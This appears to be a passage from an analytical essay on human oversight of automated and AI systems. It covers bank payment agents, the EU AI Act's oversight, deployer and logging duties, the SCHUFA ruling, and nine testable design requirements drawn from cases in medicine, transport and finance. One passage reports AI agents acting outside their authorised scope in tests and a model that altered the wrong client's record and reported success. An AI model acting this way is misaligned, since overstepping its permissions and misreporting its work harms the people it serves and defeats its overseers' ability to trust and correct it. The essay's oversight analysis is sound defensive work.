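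British banks and insurers had said much the same at three roundtables held by the Bank of England in late 2025 (Bank of England, 2026). Participants thought that agents challenged the idea of a human in the loop, and that tracing how inputs lead to outputs was no longer a tenable way to check the most complex systems. Several preferred to test and monitor the whole system and set guardrails around its outcomes. These are the firms' opinions, not the Bank's, and the firms would save money if supervisors asked for fewer individual reviews.

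If a bank's agents propose 100,000 payments a day and a person reviews 10 per cent of them for three minutes each, the reviews take 500 hours a day, or about 71 people working seven hours each. At 1 per cent, the bank needs about seven people and can give them cases that warrant three minutes of review.

Making a senior person accountable for the whole process gives them a reason to set sensible limits and check that they hold, but unlike approval of a payment, it cannot stop a transfer that is about to leave. Accountability may also be hard to apply. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard argues that Britain's rules on senior managers' personal responsibility do not fully settle what happens when an AI tool that makes its own decisions behaves unreasonably. Under the tracing condition described earlier, a manager who answers for an agent must also understand what it can do. Insurance Journal's *Bank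 CEOs’ AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* (2026) reports a related concern from a European Banking Authority official, who wants bankers always to be able to explain to customers and regulators how they use AI.

A bank can combine the two approaches by keeping individual approval for payments that are large, unusual or impossible to reverse, and relying on limits and monitoring for the rest. Most of the protection then comes from the limits. AI developers disclosed in 2026 that agents had acted outside their authorised scope during tests, so a bank needs to test the limits as well as the agent's behaviour within them. It could give an agent a copy of the payment system, withdraw its permission halfway through a task, offer it an unlisted account and an invoice that it could split, then compare the ledger with the log. The agent's own report is not enough, because in Sohail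 and Haider's trials the model changed the wrong client's record and reported success.

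## The EU AI Act's requirement of human oversight

The European Union has made human oversight of AI a legal duty, whereas Singapore's framework for AI agents is voluntary. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers *high-risk* systems, which include some medical devices and software for hiring and credit scoring. The Act divides this duty between the *provider*, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the *deployer*, which uses it.

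Suppose a bank buys a system that scores loan applicants from 0 to 1,000 and recommends refusal below 500. A loan officer sees the recommendation and issues the decision. The vendor is the provider, the bank is the deployer, and the loan officer is the person who oversees the system.

### What Article 14 asks of the provider

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the consolidated text of July 2026, which has five paragraphs. Under the first two, the provider must design the system, including its screens and controls, so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights in normal use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. It matters most for risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy. In lending, one such risk is discrimination.

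The third paragraph requires oversight measures proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build them into the product, where technically feasible, or specify them for the deployer to carry out. For example, the vendor might make the officer type a reason before she confirms a refusal, and tell the bank to have a second officer review a sample of refusals each week. Because the provider may use either kind of measure alone, a vendor could try to leave most of the work to the bank's staff.

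The fourth paragraph lists what the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The officer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect faults. If the system learned mainly from salaried applicants, she needs to know that its scores for self-employed people are less reliable. She must be able to interpret the output, so she has to know whether a score of 480 means a 10 or a 30 per cent chance of default. She must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case.

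Finally, she must be able to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. Stopping a scoring system injures nobody, but the delay may make an applicant lose the house they are trying to buy. The bank therefore needs officers who can still assess applications without a score.

The same list names automation bias and says the provider must enable the overseer to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on the system's output. This is a weak protection, because people can know about the bias and still follow a wrong suggestion, as some of the doctors in the experiments described earlier probably did. A breach is also hard to prove. If a loan officer wrongly confirms a refusal, an investigator must show that the officer deferred to the score instead of agreeing with it for independent reasons. Even showing that the refusal was wrong may be impossible, because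 an applicant who never receives a loan cannot prove they would have repaid it.

### Two people for a biometric match

The fifth paragraph sets a stricter rule for *remote biometric identification*, which means identifying people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. This puts people in the loop, a role that Baum and Laux compare to a gate. The rest of Article 14 does not require anyone to approve each output.

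The benefit depends on the two people judging independently. If each wrongly confirms 20 per cent of false matches, and their errors are independent, both confirm only 4 per cent (0.2 × 0.2). If the second always follows the first, the figure stays at 20 per cent. Even without conferring, the two may make the same mistake if both see a high confidence score next to the photographs.

EU or national law can waive the two-person check as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. A false match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the exception may remove the check where an error does the most harm.

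### The deployer's duties and the logs

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer, here the bank, to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must have that authority in practice as well as formally. NaviHealth's case managers risked dismissal if they strayed from an algorithm's projections, and a bank officer who loses her bonus for overriding too many scores is in a similar position.

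The bank must also tell applicants that it uses such a system. If it has reason to think the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the vendor and the authorities. Financial institutions that comply with the internal governance rules in financial services law count as having met the AI Act's duty to monitor the system. This concession avoids duplicate paperwork, but it makes the quality of monitoring depend on rules that regulators may not have written with AI in mind.

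Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs should help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. For remote biometric identification, the logs must at least show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match, and who verified it. Article 12 sets no such minimum for credit scoring, and does not expressly require a bank's log to show whether an officer overrode the score, how long the officer took, or what reason the officer gave. An outsider would need these details to judge the officer's work.

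The bank must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law sets a different period. Six months would be too short to evaluate overrides in lending. If a borrower defaults in the second year, the bank may already have deleted the record showing that the officer approved the loan against the system's advice.

### What an inspector could test

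An inspector can test compliance with some of these requirements at the bank, while others mostly lead to documents in which the company describes its own arrangements.

| Demand | What an inspector could do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Understand limits and detect faults | Plant wrong scores among applications and count how many the officers catch | Test |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Read the training material and attendance list | Description |
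| Interpret the output | Ask officers what a score of 480 means | Test |
| Disregard, override or reverse | Override a refusal and see whether the loan goes ahead | Test |
| Stop the system | Press stop and time how long automatic outputs continue | Test |
| Measures in proportion to the risk | Read the provider's reasoning | Description |
| Competence and training | Read certificates, unless the bank also tests its officers | Mostly description |
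| Authority | Compare the pay and appraisals of officers who override often and rarely | Record |
| Support | Divide the officers' working hours by their number of cases | Record |
| Logging | Ask for the full log of a refusal from five months ago | Test |

Articles 14 and 26 do not prescribe any of these tests or set a pass mark. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, virtually any arrangement could count as compliant, because a company can argue afterwards that its approach was the best possible. Companies may not prepare even that argument. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes teams that point to an organisational chart and assume it proves human oversight.

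A useful test can be small. If an officer catches all of 14 planted errors without knowing which cases are planted, the bank can be 95 per cent confident that she catches more than 80 per cent of errors of that kind (0.8¹⁴ ≈ 0.04). If she misses one, the bank needs 22 planted errors to support the same conclusion.

### Which systems, and from when

None of these duties applies yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026 through an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the two new dates, which depend on the annex of the Act that covers the system:

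| Systems | Examples | Duties apply |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | Credit scoring, hiring, education, law enforcement | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under the EU safety laws in Annex I, Section A | Medical devices that need an outside assessment | From 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery, which the Omnibus moved to Section B | Industrial robots | Through amended machinery rules, by 2 August 2028 |
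| Other products in Section B | Aircraft, cars | Through each sector's own rules |

National Law Review confirms that credit assessment falls under the first date. The last row means that Article 14 will not apply directly to most of the vehicles and aircraft described earlier. The Commission must, however, take the Act's requirements into account when it writes aviation rules. Annex III lists neither share trading nor ordinary payments, so Knight's order router and the bakery's payment agent would probably fall outside the high-risk duties.

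Systems that are on the market before the relevant date stay outside the rules unless their design later changes significantly. The exemption covers a whole type and model, so if the vendor lawfully sells one copy of its scoring system in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design to other banks without new duties. Lenders regularly refit their models to recent data, and these systems would lose the exemption if regulators treat refitting as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

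The Omnibus also softened a separate duty to ensure that staff understand AI. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 26 still requires overseers to be competent, including a bank's loan officers when they oversee AI.

### Standards and guidance

A *harmonised standard* is a technical document that turns a legal requirement into specific steps. Once the Commission has published a reference to the standard, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the law. Langer and colleagues reported in April 2025 that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC were developing a trustworthiness framework relevant to testing human oversight, and that an international standard, ISO/IEC 42105, was also being prepared. The recitals published in the Official Journal in July 2026 list the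 delay in standards among the main reasons for postponing the high-risk duties.

The missing standards matter a great deal for credit scoring because the vendor assesses its own system before sale. Among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems currently require assessment by an outside body. Without a standard that specifies how to test oversight, the vendor also chooses the test.

The Commission has to issue guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, which include human oversight, and the Omnibus added the deployer's duties in Article 26. The amended provision sets no date for these guidelines, but it requires guidelines on combining the Act with product safety law by 1 August 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) lists the product safety guidelines among those still to come. The Commission has also published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk,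 according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. These help a bank work out whether Article 14 applies, but don't cover how to comply with it. In November, McClune (2026), in *AI’s human in the loop means you*, still complained that nobody had explained how companies should fill the overseer's role or how authorities would enforce it.

### When a credit score is the decision

Lenders are already subject to Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which predates the AI Act. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of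 view and contest the decision.

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21) that the word "solely" does not necessarily exclude cases in which a person formally decides after seeing a score. A lender had refused an applicant a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When the applicant asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA gave only general information, citing trade secrecy. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

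The Court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Had it ruled otherwise, SCHUFA would have been outside Article 22 because it did not decide on the loan, and the lender could not have explained to the applicant a calculation it did not know. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led lenders to refuse a consumer loan.

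The Court did not say how much reliance is too much. Suppose the bank refuses 990 of 1,000 applicants who score below 500. The officers may have followed the score, or they may have examined each file and reached the same conclusion. To find out which, the bank could give some officers a file with a score of 450 and others the same file with a score of 650. If their decisions differ sharply, the officers are drawing strongly on the score. This holds even if the score is accurate, because the legal test concerns reliance.

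Baum and Laux note that many lawyers read Article 22 as a demand for a human in the loop, whereas Article 14 requires a different kind of involvement. A bank could therefore satisfy one rule and breach the other. If its officers confirm every refusal without reading the file, a person is in the loop, but the score probably still counts as the decision under *SCHUFA*, and nobody oversees the system effectively. If the system instead sends refusals by itself while a skilled officer monitors it and can reverse any of them, the bank might satisfy Article 14, but it would need one of the exceptions in Article 22 because the refusals would be fully automated.

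### Green's criticism

The best-known objection to oversight rules came before the AI Act was adopted. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies and argued that they wrongly assume people can catch an algorithm's errors. The research he reviewed suggests that people cannot do this reliably, and that they often accept wrong outputs and override correct ones. Green argued that oversight rules therefore do harm, because they make a flawed system look safe enough to adopt and let the vendor and the agency shift blame to the employee who was supposed to catch the error.

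Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one for that decision at all and show with empirical evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review and approve the justification through a democratic process. Public approval suits government better than private lending, but a bank could give its supervisor the same kind of evidence.

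Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, also argues that the AI Act and similar laws require oversight to be present but "fail to operationalize the capacity for oversight". The difficulty is greatest when a system detects patterns people cannot perceive, because the overseer cannot verify its output. Htin suggests *friction*, such as making a judge record her reasoning before she sees a risk score. In the bank, the officer would enter a provisional decision before the score appears. The bank could then measure how often the score changes her mind, though she would lose some of the time the system was meant to save.

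### How far the text answers it

Article 14 of the Act requires that people can *effectively* oversee the system, and Article 26 requires that overseers have competence, training, authority and support, so the claim that the Act requires only a person's presence is unfair to its wording. A bank that assigns oversight to an untrained officer, or punishes her for overriding scores, breaks the law even if she signs every decision. The Act also partly addresses Green's worry that oversight will excuse a bad system, because the provider must meet the requirements on data, accuracy and robustness however good the overseer is.

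Green's claim about human ability also needs qualifying. In the Swedish breast-screening trial described earlier, radiologists working with AI found more cancers than those working without it, so people and software can do well together when they divide the work sensibly. But this supports Green's demand for evidence, since nobody could have known without a trial that this arrangement would work.

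The Act requires the provider to enable oversight and the deployer to assign suitable people to it, but neither has to show before use that those people catch errors. Article 27, as adopted in 2024, also requires lenders that use credit scoring to assess its effects on fundamental rights before first use. This requirement is the closest to Green's proposal, but for human oversight, lenders only have to describe the measures, without showing that they work.

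Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that the Act also mistakes where good oversight comes from. Article 14 concentrates on the relationship between one person and one system, whereas she thinks oversight depends on the relationships that professionals using the system have with each other, with its developers and with the people their decisions affect. A score can look so certain that an officer stops asking colleagues about doubtful cases, and the officer's judgement may then weaken. Banks draws on sociological research about expertise and does not test whether such relationships reduce errors, but her account fits the naviHealth case, in which pressure from managers mattered more than anything the system displayed.

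The law covers some of these relationships. Article 26 requires the bank to support its overseers, alert the vendor to risks and tell applicants about the system. But an applicant's right to put their case to a person comes from the GDPR and applies only in certain cases. An officer who never speaks to applicants could satisfy Article 14, even though an applicant may be the only one who knows that a recorded debt belongs to someone else.

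The Commission could address much of Green's criticism without another change in the law. Because the Act already uses the word "effectively", the Commission's guidelines could state that companies should support a claim of effective oversight with test results from people who do the job. Langer and colleagues caution that such tests take considerable money and expertise, but the vendor and its customers could share the cost. The vendor would test its interface with officers from several banks, and each bank would then plant a few dozen errors among its applications to test its own staff.

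## What the cases have in common: design requirements and how to test them

The EU AI Act requires effective oversight but sets no test for it. The cases from medicine, transport and finance suggest nine requirements for any system that acts within limits, each of which an inspector can test. Most of the cases are failures, because authorities investigate failures in public and rarely study systems that work. The list therefore shows which gaps have caused harm, but nobody has shown that meeting all nine requirements makes a system safe.

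An invented example shows how the tests work. In an intensive care unit, an AI controller adjusts the flow of a drug that keeps a patient's blood pressure up. It may set the flow between 2 and 10 millilitres an hour and change it by at most 1 millilitre an hour every five minutes. A nurse can take over by hand.

### Limits and their enforcement

*Declared limits* have to account for the hazards the operator already knows about. Uber's did not account for people crossing between junctions. To test the hospital's limits, an inspector describes 40 patients and situations, and two people who did not design the system separately mark each one as inside or outside the limits. The limits fail if the two disagree about any of them, or if a known hazard, such as a second drug that raises blood pressure, falls inside the limits without evidence that the controller can handle it.

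*Enforcement outside the model* was missing at Knight Capital, which had set a $2 million limit but never connected it to the software that sent the orders. To test for this requirement, the inspector can replace the AI controller with a program written to break the rules, which requests 50 millilitres an hour, then a negative flow, then two increases within one minute. The test fails if any forbidden command reaches the pump, because fixed code that works correctly should block every one. As with the aircraft monitor, the result remains valid when the vendor retrains the controller.

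The inspector should also falsify one blood-pressure reading, because one faulty sensor was enough to make the Boeing 737 MAX push its nose down. The system fails the test if that reading alone causes a dangerous change in the flow.

*Limits on total effect* are necessary because a series of permitted actions can add up to a dangerous one. Citigroup, for example, capped single orders but not whole baskets. If the controller starts at 2 millilitres an hour and immediately begins raising the flow by 1 every five minutes, it reaches 10 on the eighth increase. The patient receives about 7.7 millilitres in the first hour instead of 2, although no single change broke a rule. If the hospital has set an hourly cap of 6 millilitres, the pump should alert the nurse and return to the last flow she approved before the total reaches the cap, and it fails the test if the controller can carry on raising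 the flow.

### Stopping in time

*A safe state examined for its own harms* might have prevented the injuries in San Francisco, where a Cruise taxi pulled over with a woman underneath it. On the ward, stopping the drug could make the patient's blood pressure collapse. Keeping the latest flow rate is dangerous if that rate was the mistake, and returning to the last rate the nurse approved may mean using one that is hours out of date. The inspector triggers each safe state on a simulated patient who is stable, one who is bleeding and one who has just received a wrong dose. The hospital fails the test if any of these patients would have been better off without the safe state and the designers have provided no alternative.

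*Measured time to intervene* replaces assumptions such as Boeing's that pilots would respond to a fault within three seconds. The hospital can hold unannounced drills with simulated patients during day and night shifts, and time each one from the start of the fault until the flow is safe. Any drill that takes longer than the patient can tolerate is a failure, however good the average. If staff succeed in 29 out of 29 drills, the hospital can be 95 per cent confident that they would succeed more than 90 per cent of the time (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.05). But this could still mean almost one failure in ten, so a fault that kills quickly also needs an automatic response.

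An overload test checks for the problem Waymo had in the San Francisco power cut, when many cars requested help at once. The inspector sets off the alarms of eight simulated patients together, because drills with one patient would not reveal this problem. The test fails if any patient waits longer than the time before harm, even if staff reach the other seven quickly.

### People, records and changes

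An overseer must have enough information, authority and time to act on what she sees, unlike naviHealth's case managers, who risked dismissal if they departed from an algorithm's projections. To test this, the inspector plants wrong settings among simulated cases during a busy shift, without telling the nurse which cases contain them. The hospital fails if the nurse catches a smaller share of the errors than it set beforehand, or if she spots an error but needs permission to act from someone who is not there.

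Some of the errors should be visible only in information from outside the system, such as a blood pressure reading that the nurse takes by hand. In the University of York's *Human control of AI and autonomy* (2019), the safety engineer John McDermid warns that control may be illusory if the overseer has only the information the system provides. She may then simply click "OK" on whatever it recommends.

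*Records that an outsider can use to reconstruct events* would have helped regulators after the Cruise accident, when they relied on the company to show them its video. To test this requirement, the inspector stages an incident, films it, and gives the log to someone who was not there. That person has a day to work out what the controller proposed, what the code blocked, who intervened and when. The system fails if the account differs from the film on any of these points, or if the inspector can delete a log entry without leaving a trace.

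Systems need a *fresh review whenever limits widen*. Citigroup tripled a price threshold during the pandemic and never revisited it. To test this requirement, a technician tries to raise the controller's maximum flow from 10 to 15 without approval, and the inspector compares every limit in force with the one the hospital last tested. The system fails if it accepts the change or if any limit is wider than the one last tested. Retraining the controller should also prompt new tests of how it behaves within its limits.

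*A named person responsible* needs to understand the system and have the power to change it. After the crash in Tempe, prosecutors charged the operator, who had made none of the company's design decisions. To test this requirement, the inspector telephones the named person without warning and asks them to state the limits, describe the last failed test and lower the maximum flow on a simulated pump. The hospital fails if the person cannot be reached, cannot answer or lacks the power to make the change.

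Naming two overseers can be worse than naming one, because each may leave the work to the other. *Keeping an Eye on AI* documents this risk in a hiring system with two formally designated overseers. The inspector can detect the problem by asking each overseer separately who would stop the system.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Who sets the limit | What enforces it | Safe state | Time before harm | Proof offered |
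|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescription renewals in Utah | The state and the company | Code for drugs and doses; the system's judgement for complications | Refer to a physician | Days, for some drug interactions | How often the company's physicians agree |
| Swedish breast-screening trial | The trial's designers | A radiologist reads every image | Two radiologists read it | Months or years | Cancers found between screening rounds |
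| Nursing-home coverage | Medicare and the insurer | A medical director's opinion | Continued payment, which Frances Walter did not get | Days after payment stops | A signature |
| Uber's test car | Uber | Software for route and speed; the operator for everything else | The operator takes over | 2 to 4 seconds | Training and rare video checks |
| Driverless taxis in California | The company, under a state permit | Software for area and speed | Stop in the lane or pull over | Seconds in a collision; minutes in a blockage | Safety case, test miles and crash reports |
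| Taxiing aircraft with a monitor | Engineers | A verified monitor and brakes | Standing still | 3 seconds at the switching point | A mathematical proof with stated assumptions |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Boeing, with the regulator's approval | MCAS itself, for each activation | Pilots cut the power to the stabiliser | About 10 seconds | An assumed pilot response |
| Knight Capital | Knight, under a federal rule | Nothing connected to the router | Stop sending orders | $10 million lost each minute | The chief executive's certificate |
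| Citigroup's basket | Citigroup | Hard blocks on single orders; warnings that traders could override | Suspend or cancel orders | Minutes | Tests of one system at a time |
| A bank's payment agent | The bank and its customer | Code outside the model | Hold or refuse the payment | Until the money leaves | Logs and small trials |
| Credit scoring under the AI Act | The vendor and the bank | A loan officer | Decide without the score | Days or weeks | The vendor's own assessment |

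The last column shows that Uber, Boeing, Knight and the nursing-home insurer relied respectively on training, an assumption, a certificate and a signature. None of these measured whether the safeguard worked, so none of the companies had a reliable way to find the fault beforehand. This pattern does not prove that weak evidence causes accidents, because other companies may have had equally weak evidence and better luck.

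### Why the sectors differ

The same nine requirements call for different designs, partly because only some systems can simply stop. McDermid separates systems that an automatic off switch makes safe, such as an exchange that suspends trading in a share, from those that must keep working until they reach a state of minimum risk. A car may need a few tens of seconds to reach the roadside, and a ship several days to reach port. Engineers who rely on an off switch have to show that the system detects trouble in time and that shutting down does no harm. For a ship, they have to show that it can keep operating safely while partly broken, which McDermid considers the hardest case to prove.

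Review after the event works only while people can still undo the action. Suppose a bank can recall a payment for 24 hours and its staff check all payments every Friday evening. If errors are spread evenly over the week, staff find only one in seven in time to recall the payment. Daily checks would catch them all but take up staff time more often. A hospital cannot recall a dose it has given, so it has to rely more on limits and checks beforehand.

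How quickly harm can occur also determines where a person can be useful. Sharma and Pursiainen match different forms of oversight to tasks in critical infrastructure. They have software balance an electricity grid within milliseconds, and let people supervise predictive maintenance, where there is time to override a mistake. A person must approve each step in restoring service after a failure, because a wrong step could cause major damage. In a crisis, people set the goals and limits themselves. One electricity company may need all four arrangements, so it should also test how control passes from one to another.

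In some sectors, people never learn whether a decision was right. Breast-screening programmes discover many missed cancers within two years, but a bank cannot learn whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan. The bank can plant factual errors in loan files, such as a debt that belongs to someone else, and see whether loan officers find them. This measures how well they check the file, not how well they judge risk. Utah's pilot relies on agreement with an expert, which is the weakest substitute for knowing the outcome.

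The cases also differ in who does the inspecting. Independent investigators examined the Tempe crash, but Doctronic's own physicians judge its system and Knight's staff reviewed their own controls. A company without an outside inspector could let its customers, insurer or regulator choose the test cases and the date, so that the company cannot prepare for them.

### The hierarchy of controls

Safety engineers rank protective measures in a *hierarchy of controls*, from most to least preferred: eliminating the hazard, replacing it with something less dangerous, adding a technical barrier, changing how people work, and giving them protective equipment. On the ward, the hospital could eliminate the hazard by having nurses set the flow, or replace the controller with software that only suggests a setting. A separate limiter on the pump is a technical barrier, while training and sign-off are changes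 to how people work. Protective equipment has no close equivalent here.

Under the hierarchy, the hospital must decide whether to automate the task at all before it applies the nine requirements. The hierarchy also ranks a coded limit above a person who signs off. The Tempe crash supports that order, but MCAS was a technical measure too, so a technical barrier should rank higher only if it passes tests.

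International standards take a similar approach. According to Sharma and Pursiainen, ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers the use of non-AI safety functions around equipment that AI controls. ISO/IEC TS 8200 covers whether people can observe a system and take control from it, and how the system reacts to uncertainty. None of the nine requirements directly tests the reaction to uncertainty. An inspector could test it by sending the controller blood-pressure patterns unlike any in its training data and checking whether it hands over to the nurse or carries on as usual.

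### Oversight measured by harm

*Keeping an Eye on AI* sets a higher standard than the nine tests. It defines human oversight as deliberate activity to reduce risk, and measures the effectiveness of that oversight by how much it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. A hospital could pass every test above without knowing whether patients do better. To find out, it would have to compare wards with and without the arrangement, as the Swedish trial did for breast screening.

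The framework also helps to explain a poor result. Suppose the nurses on each of two wards catch only 60 per cent of the planted errors. On one ward, the blood-pressure trend is on a different screen, so the nurses lack the information. On the other, they see the trend but misread it. The first ward needs a better display and the second needs training. The framework distinguishes these cases because it treats having the information, noticing it and interpreting it as separate conditions. Its further conditions are that the overseer is able and willing to act and that a useful action is available.

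The framework's second addition is oversight at several levels. A nurse corrects one setting, engineers look for faults across many patients, and compliance staff can order changes. Without the engineers, nobody would notice a fault like the Epic Sepsis Model's, which no single clinician could see. According to the framework, attackers may also target the oversight itself. Security testers should therefore try to put a false normal reading on the nurse's screen and to trigger the stop control from outside the hospital.

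The researchers applied their documentation template to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. The template helped them find unclear responsibilities, but they used it only to describe oversight and did not measure whether that oversight prevented harm.

### More than a stop button

Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, argues that an emergency stop is too blunt. People hesitate to use it if restarting is slow or expensive. Some lorry drivers switch off automatic braking to avoid unwanted braking where cars join a motorway close in front of them, and then forget to switch it back on. Herrmann proposes a button that suspends automatic braking for a set time and signals when it is active again.

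He describes six levels of intervention, in rising order of mental effort. On the ward, a nurse might pause the controller while she moves the patient, set the flow herself, or change the patient's target blood pressure. She might also try a new target to see how the controller reacts, schedule a different one for the night, or adjust two pumps whose drugs affect each other. Everyone involved must be able to tell when each intervention begins and ends, undo its effects where necessary, and find it in the records afterwards. If staff keep making the same correction, the hospital should change the system.

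This adds a useful test to the list. After each drill, the inspector checks whether the system has returned to its normal state and whether the next shift knows. But two of Herrmann's ideas conflict with the nine requirements. Users who can change thresholds could widen a limit without review, so the hospital should let nurses move a threshold only within a range it has already tested.

Automatic resumption is also dangerous if the person intervened because of a fault, as the pilots did with MCAS. The system can resume by itself after a pause for a temporary situation, but after a suspected fault it should stay off until a person restarts it. Herrmann acknowledges that nobody has built a complete interface of the kind he describes, so there is no experimental evidence that it works better than a stop button.

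### The same pattern in four engineering fields

Al-Refai and colleagues find bounded autonomy in all four fields they survey, including power systems and communication networks. In the designs they consider most credible, a language model interprets a request and plans, but a separate, predictable component carries out the action. In a power system, for example, the model passes the numerical work to established grid software. The checks run on timescales from milliseconds for a robot's motors to hours for recovering a computing job.

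The survey presents this repetition as the strongest evidence across the four fields that unrestricted autonomy is not currently viable in critical infrastructure. It is good evidence of what engineers are willing to trust but weaker evidence of safety, because many of the systems are research prototypes and the survey does not compare accident rates with and without limits.

The survey also shows that applied systems fall well short of the nine requirements. It rates systems on safety, robustness, transparency, accountability and security, and finds no applied system that is strong on more than two or three of these. Many record a plan or a tool call, but an investigator still cannot trace a failure from the original request to the final action. The survey recommends requiring stronger evidence when the consequences of failure are more severe, as aviation does. The nine requirements would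 benefit from the same grading, because a system that could kill someone needs more than 29 stop drills and one that sorts invoices needs fewer.

The survey is more permissive on one point, as it suggests that some applications could use a level of autonomy that grows with positive feedback. If the growth is automatic, it breaks the requirement for fresh review, because a good record within narrow limits provides little evidence about wider ones. Utah's approach of having an official approve each stage is safer if the official has enough data.

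Calvert adds two elements from the literature on meaningful human control. One is redundancy, such as a remote supervisor who can take over if the user and the machine both fail. The other is *contestability*, which gives people affected by a decision a way to challenge it. The nine requirements cover operators and inspectors but not patients and customers. An inspector could test contestability by filing a complaint about a planted error and timing the correction. The system fails if the correction arrives after the harm, as it did for Frances Walter.

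### Does review cost more than automation saves?

Critics of these requirements can argue that reviewers, drills and planted errors use up the money that automation was meant to save. Suppose a clerk who earns 30 euros an hour spends ten minutes on an insurance claim, at a cost of 5 euros. A system handles the claim for 1 euro and saves 4. If someone on the same wage checks every claim for three minutes, the check costs 1.50 euros and leaves a saving of 2.50. But if a proper check takes eight minutes, it costs 4 euros and the saving disappears.

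The insurer can keep most of the saving by relying on coded limits and checking one claim in ten for eight minutes, at an average cost of 0.40 euros per claim. Testing is a fixed cost, so its cost per claim falls as the number of claims rises. A test programme of 60,000 euros a year adds 0.60 euros per claim if the insurer handles 100,000 claims a year, but 12 euros if it handles 5,000.

The objection is therefore right about small deployments and about work that takes as long to check as to do, but wrong as a general rule. In the Swedish trial, AI support greatly reduced the radiologists' workload without removing them from any case. Small operators could share the cost of tests, and otherwise they may do better not to automate. A fair calculation also has to include rare losses such as Knight's $460 million, which would have paid for a great many tests.

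### Can anyone set limits for a general-purpose system?

A pump has one flow rate, but a general-purpose AI agent can write, search, program and negotiate, so its developers cannot list every situation it will face. Sharma and Pursiainen similarly note that infrastructure crises can exceed anything the designers imagined. Al-Refai and colleagues report that none of the four fields they cover has yet mapped systematically where its agents' guarantees stop holding, so even specialised systems often lack well-defined limits.

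But as with the bakery's payment agent, code can limit an agent's actions without anyone having to predict them. Calvert describes a more flexible scheme from the weapons debate, in which rules set the human control a system needs according to what it does, where and how. A bank might let an agent pay known suppliers by itself during office hours but require approval for a new payee or a payment at night.

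This reply works for actions that code can recognise and measure, but not for advice, such as guidance about a pension, because no cap on sums or tools can prevent a wrong answer. The bank can restrict the agent to certain topics, but software has to interpret each question to identify its topic, and it may be wrong. Because such a limit depends on judgement, the bank should not present it as equivalent to a cap on payments. The bank also needs to test the answers with experts and send the riskiest questions to a person.

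Designers cannot write limits for crises they have not imagined, but they can have the system hand over control when conditions are unfamiliar. Sharma and Pursiainen acknowledge that people may also do badly in a crisis, because stress and too much information impair their judgement. They therefore recommend simulation and exercises, which suggests that stop drills should include some events that appear in no manual.

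### When people make a better system worse

People can add errors to the output of a good enough system, as the earlier calculation for medical review showed. Calvert describes Missy Cummings's argument that machines outperform people at various tasks and that engineers should certify machines for those tasks instead of relying on human control. The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled lend this some support, because people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone.

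Human review can reduce or increase a system's errors depending on which cases are reviewed. In a hypothetical example, a system handles 10,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. Reviewers correct 60 per cent of the errors they see but spoil 1 per cent of the correct results. If they review every case, they correct 60 errors and create 99, so the total rises to 139. If fixed rules instead select 500 unusual cases containing 50 of the errors, the same reviewers correct 30 and create four or five, so the total falls to about 75.

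An operator should therefore record whether each override improved the outcome, whenever the outcome is known. If overrides do more harm than good, the operator should withdraw the power to change single cases but keep the power to stop the system or narrow its limits. The second power is still needed because a system that outperforms its overseers in normal conditions may do much worse after a sensor fails or conditions change, and its average score will not show this in time.

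People remain in control under certification too, because somebody has to decide that the evidence is good enough. Calvert and McDermid both regard that decision as a form of human control exercised before the system runs. But Calvert reports that engineers have no established way to certify that an autonomous system will outperform people in safety-critical work. Until they have one, an operator who wants to remove the human reviewer should first run the system and the reviewer on the same cases, including rare and difficult ones, and have an outsider count the errors.
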